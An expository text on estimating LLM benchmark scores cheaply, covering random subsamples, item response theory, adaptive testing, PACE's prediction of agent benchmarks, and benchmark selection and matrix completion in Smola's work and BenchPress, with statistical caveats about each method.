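Some benchmarks are expensive only because they are long. An evaluator can draw some of the questions at random, run a new model on those alone, and use the average score to estimate the full score. This is the easiest case for a proxy because the sample tests the same thing as the full benchmark in the same way. The only source of error is which questions happen to be drawn.

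If a model would solve a proportion p of the benchmark's N questions, the standard error of its score on a random sample of n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1)).

The second factor is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the benchmark. For a model that solves half of a very long benchmark, the standard error is 7.1 points with 50 questions and 3.5 points with 200, so halving the error takes four times as many questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the error on 19 benchmarks, using complete results for at least 84 models on each. Random samples of 50, 100 and 200 questions missed the full score by an average of 4.8, 3.3 and 2.1 points.

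The share of variance explained, like reliability, depends on how far apart the models are. If their full scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 questions explain 0.67 of the variance and 200 explain 0.89. The real shares will be somewhat higher if every model answers the same sample, because an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together, which doesn't affect the correlation.

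### Choosing informative questions

A random sample usually includes some questions that almost every model gets right and some that almost every model gets wrong. These do little to separate one model from another. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, puts a number on how much each question helps. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

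p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The parameter a is the question's *discrimination*, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers estimate both from the answers of many earlier models.

The *information* that a question gives about a model is a²p(1 − p), and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. If a = 1, a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives 0.25 units of information, while a question whose difficulty is 2 points below the model's ability gives 0.105. Fifty matched questions give a standard error of 0.28, and fifty of the easier ones give 0.44. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on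 MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions.

The best questions for a weak model are too easy for a strong one, so a fixed selection can't suit both. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) borrows its solution from adaptive exams. The method estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, selects the remaining question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate, and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions.

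They fitted the difficulties and discriminations to 102 models and tested the method on checkpoints saved during the training of six other models. To test whether the scores generalized beyond the benchmark, they used each score to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual rank.

| Questions asked | Random questions, plain average | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
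|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen questions predicted models' ranks slightly better than 500 random questions scored with a plain average. Most of that gain came from scoring by estimated ability. Adaptive selection mattered more for stability. With 500 questions, it halved the fluctuation in scores from one saved version of a model to the next, which the ability estimate alone did not reduce. It also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set. Strong models are no more likely than weak ones to give the wrong answer marked as correct, so mislabelled questions do little to separate the two, and adaptive selection rarely picks them.

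### Choosing questions that don't repeat each other

Two informative questions may give much the same information, just as two whole benchmarks may. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) uses a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance to limit this overlap. The method starts with the question whose results reveal most about the full score, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of information about the full score to information shared with the questions already chosen.

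The second stage predicts the full score from the chosen questions. Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that chance patterns affect the fit less. Their preferred version, kernel ridge regression, also gives weight to pairs of questions, because solving both questions in a pair may be better evidence of ability than the two successes counted separately.

Bowyer and colleagues fitted each method to 30 models, then measured its average error on other models across seven benchmarks, using a tenth of the questions. When the other models resembled the original 30, the combination of the new selection method and a regression stage had an error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for an item-response method from *tinyBenchmarks* and 2.8 for a plain average over random questions. Much of the gain came from the regression stage, which also improved older methods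 when added to them. With only 15 models to learn from, however, the new selection method had difficulty identifying the informative questions.

### Models stronger than any seen before

Evaluators usually want to know about a new model, which is often better than any model in the existing data. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven methods in this situation by fitting them to the weaker half of the models on each benchmark and applying them to the top 30%. When the models were similar to those used for fitting, a regression on 50 random questions had cut the average error from 4.8 to 2.9 points. On the stronger models, its error was 13.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average. Bowyer and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their own methods and also tried leaving out whole families of models, such as all those from one developer.

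| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Error, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum redundancy with kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Item response theory (*tinyBenchmarks*) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Random questions, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Random questions, corrected predictions | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The ranking was also less accurate for stronger models. Based on the Kendall correlation, which compares models in pairs, the method that worked best for similar models ordered 92% of those pairs correctly, but only 76% of pairs of stronger models. The plain average ordered about 88% correctly in both cases. An unfamiliar developer made the results only a little worse, so the main problem seems to be the new model's strength.

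The fitted methods learn from differences between the old models, so a question that none of them solved gets no useful weight. A strong new model may then solve every question in the chosen set, and the regression can't estimate how much further its ability extends. Adaptive testing has the same weakness. Hofmann and colleagues note that it assigns the same maximum difficulty to every question no earlier model solved, and they recommend refitting regularly.

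The method in the last row of the table is the safest way to use old data. It predicts the new model's answer to every question from the old models' answers, then corrects the average prediction using the questions the new model actually answered. If the predictions are useless, the result is about as good as a plain average. In Zhang and colleagues' test on stronger models, this method beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error only from 4.6 to 4.0 points. Simply asking 100 random questions instead of 50 reduced the error to 3.1 points.

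The paper also concludes that, even among similar models, doubling the size of a random sample is more accurate than using any of the other methods. Its averages don't support this for small samples, since 100 random questions had an error of 3.3 points and 50 questions with a regression had 2.9. The fitted methods are worth using to compare versions of a model during training, or variants of similar strength, but a random sample is safer for a model that may be the best yet.

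### How many questions a benchmark is worth

A sample can at best reproduce the full score, which is itself only an estimate of an ability. More questions make that estimate more precise, but they may not all provide separate evidence. For example, a model that does better than expected on one geometry question will probably do better than expected on the next. The residual on a question is the model's result minus the result expected given its ability. If residuals correlate across questions, the formula for the effective number applies to questions as it does to whole benchmarks.

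Omni-MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. For about 1,000 of its questions and 70 models, the average correlation between residuals comes to about 0.0008. That looks negligible, but every question shares it with 999 others. The effective number is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.0008) ≈ 560,

and no number of further questions of the same kind could raise it above 1/0.0008 = 1,250. For a model that solves half the questions, the standard error is then 2.1 points instead of the 1.6 that 1,000 independent questions would give, and it can never fall below 1.4.

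These limits are very uncertain because the correlation is so small, about 0.0008. Estimating a model's ability from the same answers gives the residuals a negative correlation of about 1/(n − 1), or 0.001 for 1,000 questions, so the correction for this bias is larger than the correlation being estimated. An early attempt used the number of models in the correction instead of the number of questions. It gave 0.039, almost fifty times too high, which would have limited the benchmark to the equivalent of 26 questions. Two better methods gave 0.0019 and 0.0013, and the figure of 0.0008 comes from measuring directly how information grows as questions are added.

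Smaller sets of questions give even less reliable estimates of the correlation. Samples of 50 questions gave 0.0029 with a standard deviation of 0.0030, and samples of 200 gave 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010. Within one standard deviation of the second estimate, the ceiling ranges from 400 to 2,000 questions. A team therefore can't use a pilot set of 200 to decide whether to pay experts for another 500 questions, though results from similar benchmarks might give it a rough idea.

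### Predicting one kind of test from another

A model's score on a test is harder to predict from questions of a different kind. Many of the most expensive benchmarks now test *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500. Most ordinary benchmark questions cost around a cent each. The paper presents a method for choosing 100 of these ordinary questions whose results predict a model's score on an agent benchmark.

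1. Collect the results of 14 models on a pool of about 44,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, covering skills such as reasoning, planning, coding and following instructions. Collect the same models' scores on the agent benchmark.
2. Set one model aside.
3. Choose 100 questions using the other 13 models. Some are the questions whose results have the strongest rank correlation with the agent score. For the rest, PACE multiplies that correlation by a measure of how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole pool.
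4. Fit a regression from each group of questions to the agent score, and blend the two predictions. The fit uses many resampled versions of the agent scores, so that it relies less on luck in which agent tasks the benchmark happens to include.
5. Predict the score of the model set aside, then repeat from step 2 until each of the 14 has had its turn.

A separate regression on the same questions predicts which of two models will score higher. Song and colleagues tried the method on four agent benchmarks. GAIA contains research questions that require browsing and other tools, SWE-bench Multimodal contains software problems that include images, and SWT-Bench requires writing tests that expose a bug. In the table, Pearson r is the ordinary correlation.

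| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pearson r | Share explained | 95% interval for r | Pairs in right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.12 to 0.86 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 90% |

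On average, the rank correlation is 0.81, r is 0.74, and 84% of pairs are in the right order. The average share of variance in agent scores explained is 0.56, which is a lot for a dollar or two. Some of the unexplained variance is noise in the agent scores themselves, so the share of variance explained in the underlying capability is probably higher.

### A small error beside a modest correlation

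SWE-bench Verified has the smallest average error in the table but also the lowest correlation. This can happen when the models' scores are close together, because even a poor prediction can't be far off. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a form of regression that sets most of its weights to zero. Its predictions for SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of only 0.16 with the real scores, a share of 0.03, yet its average error was 2.8 points. PACE's error of 2.1 points is only modestly lower, even though Lasso could barely distinguish between the models.

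It is hard to interpret an average error without knowing the spread of the target scores. An error of 2 points is small for a developer who wants a rough score, but large for one choosing between two models that differ by 2 points.

### What fourteen models can show

With 44,000 questions and 13 models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Even if every question's results were pure noise, the best hundred would each correlate with the target at about 0.77 or more, positively or negatively. It is therefore hard to conclude much from which questions PACE selects. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages, although the target involves only text. Song and colleagues suggest that these questions separate the leading models especially well, which may be true, but chance could also produce a similar list.

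Step 5 protects against this kind of luck, and the comparison with Lasso shows how much it matters. When Lasso was fitted to all 14 models, its predicted scores for SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of 1.00 with the real ones. On models it hadn't seen, the correlation was 0.16. PACE's correlation fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.61, which means the share of variance it explained fell from 0.76 to 0.37. Reporting only the fit to known models would make both methods look better at predicting new models' scores than they are.

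Even an honest correlation is imprecise when it comes from so few models. The usual way to find its margin of error is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With r = 0.8 and 14 models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.30, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.51 to 1.69. Converting back gives an r between 0.47 and 0.93.

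| Models | 95% interval when r = 0.8 | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 0.22 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.74 |

PACE's intervals for its four targets overlap almost completely, so its results don't establish that SWT-Bench is easier to predict than SWE-bench Verified. The interval formula is also only approximate here, because it assumes the models are independent and many of them are related. On the other hand, leaving out one model at a time tends to lower the correlation slightly, because removing a high scorer lowers the average of the remaining models and therefore the score predicted for the one removed.

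Two of Song and colleagues' checks suggest that their method is limited more by the number of models than by the number of questions. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 25 questions instead of 100, and 0.86 with 500, so using twenty times as many questions made little difference. When they dropped the resampling of agent scores in step 4, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39. The result needs to be based on more models, since one change to the fitting procedure altered it so much.

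### New models and new scaffolds

PACE's check leaves out one model at a time and predicts its score from the others, but 11 of the 14 models have a close relative that stays in the set, as Kimi K2 does when the check leaves out Kimi K2.5. The check therefore rarely shows how PACE does on an unfamiliar kind of model. It also doesn't separate models weaker than the rest from those stronger than the rest, which is where the regressions on single benchmarks failed. The 14 models date from 2025 and early 2026, so a leading model today is likely to be stronger than all of them. Song and colleagues advise refreshing the set of models periodically. They also warn that a developer who knows the 100 questions could train for them, which would raise the predicted agent score without improving the agent.

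An agent's score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries. All of PACE's agent scores come from one scaffold, OpenHands, so its predictions apply to models running in OpenHands.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for the whole when the scaffold changes, using eight agent benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Its simplest rule keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), is largest when the solve rate p is near 50%. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. With the best selection method for each check, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for new scaffolds.

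Predictions of the actual scores were less reliable. They explained 0.90 of the variance when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 0.65 for unseen scaffolds. Unlike r², this measure counts a constant offset as error, and on one web-browsing benchmark it fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A new scaffold can evidently shift the scores without much changing their order. New scaffolds aren't the only cause of the weaker predictions, though, because the predictions explained even less of the variance, 0.54, when he split the agents at random. Some of his benchmarks had as few as 13 agents, which leaves about three to test on.

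Ndzomga's correlations are also higher than PACE's partly because his proxy is part of his target. Lucky successes on the chosen tasks count towards both scores, so the two share some error. If every agent solved tasks by tossing a coin, the score on half the tasks would still correlate at 0.71 with the score on all of them, and would explain half of its variance, with no ability involved. PACE doesn't have this advantage, since its questions come from other benchmarks.

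Predicting the score itself, and not just the ranking, requires accounting for the scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, extend item response theory by splitting an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold. Another way to save money keeps all the original tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts partway through a task whether the agent will succeed, and stops there. The method cut steps by 13% to 26% on three agent benchmarks. This is a far smaller saving than PACE's, but the evidence still comes from the target's own tasks, run in the scaffold being tested.

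## Five benchmarks standing in for a full scorecard

PACE predicts one agent benchmark at a time, but developers now often report scores on 40 or more benchmarks when they release a model, and they run many of these repeatedly during training. If scores on a few whole benchmarks predict the rest, a developer could run only those few as a proxy and estimate every other score.

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A new model adds a row with only a few cells filled in, and the earlier rows show how scores on different benchmarks are correlated. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) measures how redundant such tables are using principal components, which are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. Two components capture 90% of the variance for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Capturing 90% takes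 six components for 263 text-embedding models (which turn text into numbers, for uses such as search) on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

### Predicting the missing scores

Smola's method first converts each score to standard deviations above or below the benchmark's average among earlier models. If A is the set of benchmarks the new model has run and z_A is its scores on them, the prediction for another benchmark j is

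ẑⱼ = RⱼA RAA⁻¹ z_A,

where RAA holds the correlations among the benchmarks in A and RⱼA holds their correlations with j. With only one benchmark in A, this is the correlation times the score. The formula comes from treating the scores as jointly normal (Gaussian), but it is the best linear prediction even when they aren't. That matters because all 57 MMLU subjects failed Smola's test of normality.

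The share of benchmark j's variance that this prediction explains, R²(j | A), is the combined share from earlier, with a benchmark in place of true capability as the target. Let F be the sum of these shares over all N benchmarks, counting 1 for each of the k benchmarks in A. F is the *explained variance* of the set. Smola shows that the R² over the benchmarks not run is

R² = (F − k) / (N − k).

If the correlations are exact, the best set of k benchmarks is the one with the largest F. There are usually too many possible sets to try them all, so the method adds one benchmark at a time, choosing whichever raises F most.

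### Why the most informative test is a poor proxy

Engineers face a similar problem when they decide where to put a few temperature sensors in a building. A standard solution is to choose the most informative sensors, using one of two measures. *Entropy* is the joint uncertainty of the chosen readings, so maximising it means adding the sensor whose reading is hardest to predict from those already chosen. *Mutual information* is how much the chosen readings reduce uncertainty about the others, and maximising it means starting with the sensor whose reading is easiest to predict from all the others.

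To show why neither works well for benchmarks, Smola uses an example with seven tests: three near-duplicate chemistry tests, two tests weakly related to them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with none of the others. Suppose the chemistry tests correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.2 with each weakly related test. The two weakly related tests are uncorrelated with each other, and their noisy average correlates at 0.7 with each of them and at 0.28 with each chemistry test.

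| Test | Explained variance F if chosen alone (out of 7) | Share of its own variance the other six explain |
|---|---|---|
| Each chemistry test | 2.96 | 0.93 |
| Each weak test | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Average of the weak tests | 2.22 | 0.98 |
| Outlier | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best single choice is a chemistry test, which gives an R² of (2.96 − 1)/6 = 0.33 on the other six. Choosing by mutual information picks the average first because the other tests predict it best, but the average is a worse predictor of the others, with an R² of only 0.20.

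Entropy doesn't distinguish between the tests at first, because all are equally uncertain before any has been run. Smola breaks the tie with explained variance, so selection by entropy also starts with chemistry. The second test selected is the outlier, which chemistry predicts worst, and the R² on the remaining five tests is 0.39. Adding the average instead would have given 0.56. Selection by mutual information reaches the same 0.56 with its second test, a chemistry test, but the third is another chemistry test, which adds only 0.12 to F.

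Both information measures use the logarithm of the unexplained variance, so halving a tiny variance counts as much as halving a large one, even though it reduces the prediction error much less.

A simpler rule, *facility location*, is named after the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. It scores each benchmark by its correlation with its best stand-in, the chosen benchmark it correlates with most, counts negative correlations as zero, and maximises the total. The rule ignores what benchmarks predict in combination, but it requires only pairwise correlations. Adding one benchmark at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible total, and it reached at least 96% on Smola's four main tables. The results are also easy to check. On MMLU, the rule chose the same five subjects every time, and two of them (professional psychology and a miscellaneous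 category) were the best stand-ins for 48 of the 52 others.

### Which rule predicts best

Smola compared the rules on eleven tables, repeatedly using about nine-tenths of the models to choose benchmarks and then predicting the remaining models' scores. The figures below are the average R² with five benchmarks. HELM is a set of evaluations from Stanford University, and the BenchPress table is an early version of a collection of scores from papers and model announcements.

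| Table | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| HELM MMLU | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Text embedding | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Text embedding, October 2026 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
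| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HELM Lite | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| HELM Classic | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Epoch AI's collection | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| BenchPress, early version | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0.12 |

Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of 32 comparisons with three, five or ten benchmarks, and never significantly worse. The same was true against entropy. Explained variance beat facility location in six comparisons, by at most 0.005. Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of his paper because it did better than entropy with few benchmarks, but he withdrew that advice after finding that rounding noise had broken the tie in entropy's first pick.

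The problem in the seven-test example also occurs in the pooled leaderboards. Selection by mutual information almost always picked the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto first, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The other benchmarks appeared to explain 0.95 of its variance, but on its own it explained only 0.17 of theirs, compared with 0.53 for MMLU's astronomy questions.

Careful selection matters most when very few benchmarks are used. On the text-embedding table, facility location's R² with one benchmark was 0.66, against 0.50 for a random choice, but with five benchmarks its lead shrank to 0.02. For an overall ranking, almost any choice may do. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) found that models' win rates on one of 58 MMLU datasets correlated at 0.95 or more with their win rates on all 58. Random selection needed 2.3 datasets on average to reach that correlation.

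### Promised and realised R²

An evaluator can put the estimated correlations into Smola's formula to get a predicted R² before testing anything on new models. For benchmark sets chosen by explained variance, the predicted and actual R² compare as follows.

| Table | Cells filled | Promised R², five benchmarks | Realised R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Text embedding | 77% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
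| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BenchPress, early version | 34% | 0.76 | −0.09 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing each benchmark's average. On the BenchPress table, no rule did significantly better than choosing at random.

Gaps in the table make correlations less precise and can bias the choice of benchmarks. If a third of the cells are filled at random, any two benchmarks share only about a ninth of the models, or nine of the 83 in this version of BenchPress. With nine models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. Real gaps aren't random, so some pairs share more models and some fewer. A rule that favors high correlations will then tend to choose benchmarks whose correlations are too high by chance. The predicted performance was slightly less inflated for facility location, which doesn't combine the correlations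 in a regression.

Predictions also suffer when a held-out model is missing scores, for example when it has only two of the five chosen benchmarks. Missing scores account for nearly all of the shortfall on the pooled leaderboards, and a developer who ran all five benchmarks would avoid this problem. They account for only about a fifth of the shortfall on BenchPress, where the estimated correlations were wrong. Estimating the correlations from more models would help. When Smola used only a tenth of the models to estimate them, MMLU still had over 500 models and its R² stayed at 0.92, but the R² for the pooled leaderboards fell from 0.61 to 0.14.

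Results on later models need care for a different reason, which is that R² depends on whose average serves as the baseline. With 30 older models on HELM Lite, facility location chose five benchmarks that predicted the scores of 61 later models with an R² of 0.72 measured against the older models' average, and 0.37 measured against the later models' own average. The first figure looks as good as the earlier results, but if the new models are better at everything, any benchmark will reflect that and the R² will rise. On Epoch AI's table, split at January 2025, the R² was 0.64 by the first measure and −0.96 by the second. The five scores showed that the new models were better than the old ones but did not help distinguish the new models from one another, which is usually what people want to do.

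Five benchmarks can also fail to predict scores on a new kind of benchmark. Smola removed whole groups of benchmarks, such as one type of embedding task, and chose five of the remaining benchmarks without considering the removed ones. On the embedding and pooled tables, those five predicted scores on the removed benchmarks no better than randomly chosen ones did.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a larger version of BenchPress. They collected scores from announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. By May 2026 this left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark table.

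They argue that two numbers per model account for most of the table. When they hid some scores and predicted them using different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. Two factors also explained 91% to 98% of the variance in the parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13, and six models can't differ in more than five independent ways whatever the benchmarks measure. The first factor is general capability, which raises scores on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from web-search and competition-mathematics ones.

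BenchPress uses these factors to fill in the table.

1. Convert each percentage score s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A rise from 98% to 99% then counts as much as one from 50% to 67%.
2. Put each benchmark's scores in standard-deviation units.
3. Predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

   x̂ = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂,

   where x̄, x̄ₘ and x̄_b are the averages for the whole table, the model and the benchmark. The model has two numbers of its own, u₁ and u₂, and the benchmark has v₁ and v₂. The program fits these by holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models', then the reverse, and repeating.
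4. Convert the predictions back to the original scale.

BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5 had a similar error, 4.7 points, when Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave it the scores of five similar models without any names. With the real names, its error fell to 3.5 points, perhaps because it had memorized published results. BenchPress also ranked 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose scores were at least five points apart.

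The best five benchmarks to run were chosen one at a time, each time by adding whichever most reduced the error across the table. They were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The median error with these five was 3.93 points, compared with 4.55 for a set restricted to cheap benchmarks. The cheap set consisted of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (a coding test), and MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (both sets of mathematics problems).

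These two figures are optimistic. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same table, and they say the results do not estimate how well a fixed set would work elsewhere. They also counted each score a model already had on the five benchmarks as a prediction with zero error. There could be up to 420 such scores among the 2,604, or 16%, in which case the reported median would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors in real predictions. Counting these zeros also favours popular benchmarks, since choosing one with scores for most models sets more errors to zero.

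A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each, BenchPress learned only from older models and was given a few of the new model's scores, picked at random. The median error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The known scores again counted as zero errors, which exaggerates the improvement from revealing more scores. For a model with 25 scores in the table, revealing ten makes 40% of the errors zero, so the reported median is the 17th percentile of the errors on the scores BenchPress had to predict. The figure for five scores is less affected. A well-chosen five might do better than the random ones used here.

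BenchPress has a median error under five points, even though Smola could explain almost none of the variance in an earlier version of the same table. The tables, tests and measures all differ. A median ignores how bad the worst half of the errors are, whereas R² squares every error and is very sensitive to large ones. Smola also tried other ways of estimating the correlations and filling in the scores, including one based on a few factors, and the R² never rose much above 0.30. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report an R², so it's unclear how much of the difference between models their predictions capture.

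### When a prediction is likely to fail

The error varies about fortyfold between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for this, some by correlating a feature with the error and others by deleting data and predicting again. Eight of the reasons held up whether the error was expressed in points or as a percentage of the score.

| Predictions are worse when the benchmark has | Predictions are worse when the model |
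|---|---|
| A wide spread of scores | Is not a reasoning model |
| Few models with scores | Has low scores in general |
| No other benchmark that correlates strongly with it | Has few known scores |
| | Has no close match among the other models |
| | Is much newer than the models used for fitting |

Removing every benchmark in the same category, or every model from the same developer, made no detectable difference. BenchPress evidently relies on benchmarks and models with similar scores, regardless of category or developer.

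Zeng and Papailiopoulos use these signals to estimate how far to trust each prediction. They train a second small model to predict the size of the error, using hidden scores for which the error is known. Its inputs are how much several prediction methods disagree about a score and how well the table supports the prediction, as measured by features like those above. The 20% of predictions that this model rates safest have a median error of 1.83 points, and the safest 60% have a median error of 3.10 points. The model can also provide a 90% prediction interval for each score.

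A developer could accept the safe predictions and run the benchmarks whose predictions are risky. But some predictions are safe only because nearly all models score about the same on that benchmark. These predictions, like PACE's low-error ones on SWE-bench Verified, are little help in judging which model is better.

### Choosing by cost

Choosing five benchmarks doesn't fix the number of questions, since MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 each. Smola therefore also tried picking the subject with the largest gain per question. With a limit of 1% of all MMLU questions, this reached an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for random choices. Ignoring subject size gave only 0.37, because large subjects used up the limit. Picking the smallest subjects first did nearly as well as picking by gain per question, and slightly better at some limits. However, the number of questions can be a poor measure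 of how much computation an evaluation takes. On HELM Lite, it had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the amount of text the models had to process.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues go further in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) and choose individual questions from many benchmarks at once. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their version of item response theory gives each model a general ability, which affects every question, and three further abilities that matter more for some questions than others. After each answer, the method picks the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the target tasks.

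With 16 questions, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error below 7 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because the real scores came from 128 questions per task. If a model solves half the questions in a task, the random choice of those 128 shifts its score by about 3.5 points on average.

Krumdick and colleagues count the tokens each question uses, meaning the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For GPT-4o, an average question about errors in data tables used 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. Choosing questions by their expected information divided by their expected token use cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions that used the fewest tokens, regardless of information, did not work well.

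The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose costs are higher and depend on the length of their reasoning. The researchers also split the data by task rather than by benchmark, so a held-out task could closely resemble some of the tasks that supplied the 16 questions. Scores on an entirely new kind of test would probably be harder to predict, as Smola found when he removed whole groups.

### Predictable does not mean unnecessary

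Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark can still be necessary even if its scores can now be inferred from others. Running it can show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the questions in training, and how it handles new kinds of data. A predicted score can't show any of this, because it is calculated as if the new model followed the pattern of the old ones. A model that had memorised one benchmark's answers would score well above its prediction there, but nobody would notice without running the benchmark.

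Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. The correlations come from a period when developers were trying to do well on all of these tests. They might not hold if developers trained only for the five they ran, just as they could train for PACE's 100 questions. Smola raises the same concern and suggests keeping some benchmarks mandatory and running the full set from time to time. The full runs would also provide the data to update the correlations.

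Even perfect predictions would reproduce the scorecard's errors. Most of the scores in BenchPress come from developers' own materials, and developers differ in how they prompt their models and how much reasoning they allow. Generous settings raise a developer's scores on many benchmarks at once, and this shared error helps five benchmarks predict the rest. Five benchmarks could therefore predict the other scores with an R² of 0.9 but explain much less of the variance in true capability.

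## Benchmark averages standing in for general capability

So far, every proxy has had a target that someone could measure separately, such as the full set of questions or a score on an agent benchmark. Nobody has a separate measurement of general capability, so researchers construct one from the proxies themselves. They look for the single dimension that best accounts for the correlations among many benchmarks, called the *general factor*, and use an average of benchmark scores to stand in for it. The average can measure this factor very precisely, but the scores alone can't show that the factor is the capability people care about.

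### Total variance and common variance

Two methods produce most of the published figures. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. If each of p tests has a variance of 1, the total variance is p. The first component's share of it is λ/p, where λ is the variance of that component, also known as the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. When every pair of tests correlates at r,

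first component's share = r + (1 − r)/p.

For twelve tests that all correlate at 0.73, this share is 75%.

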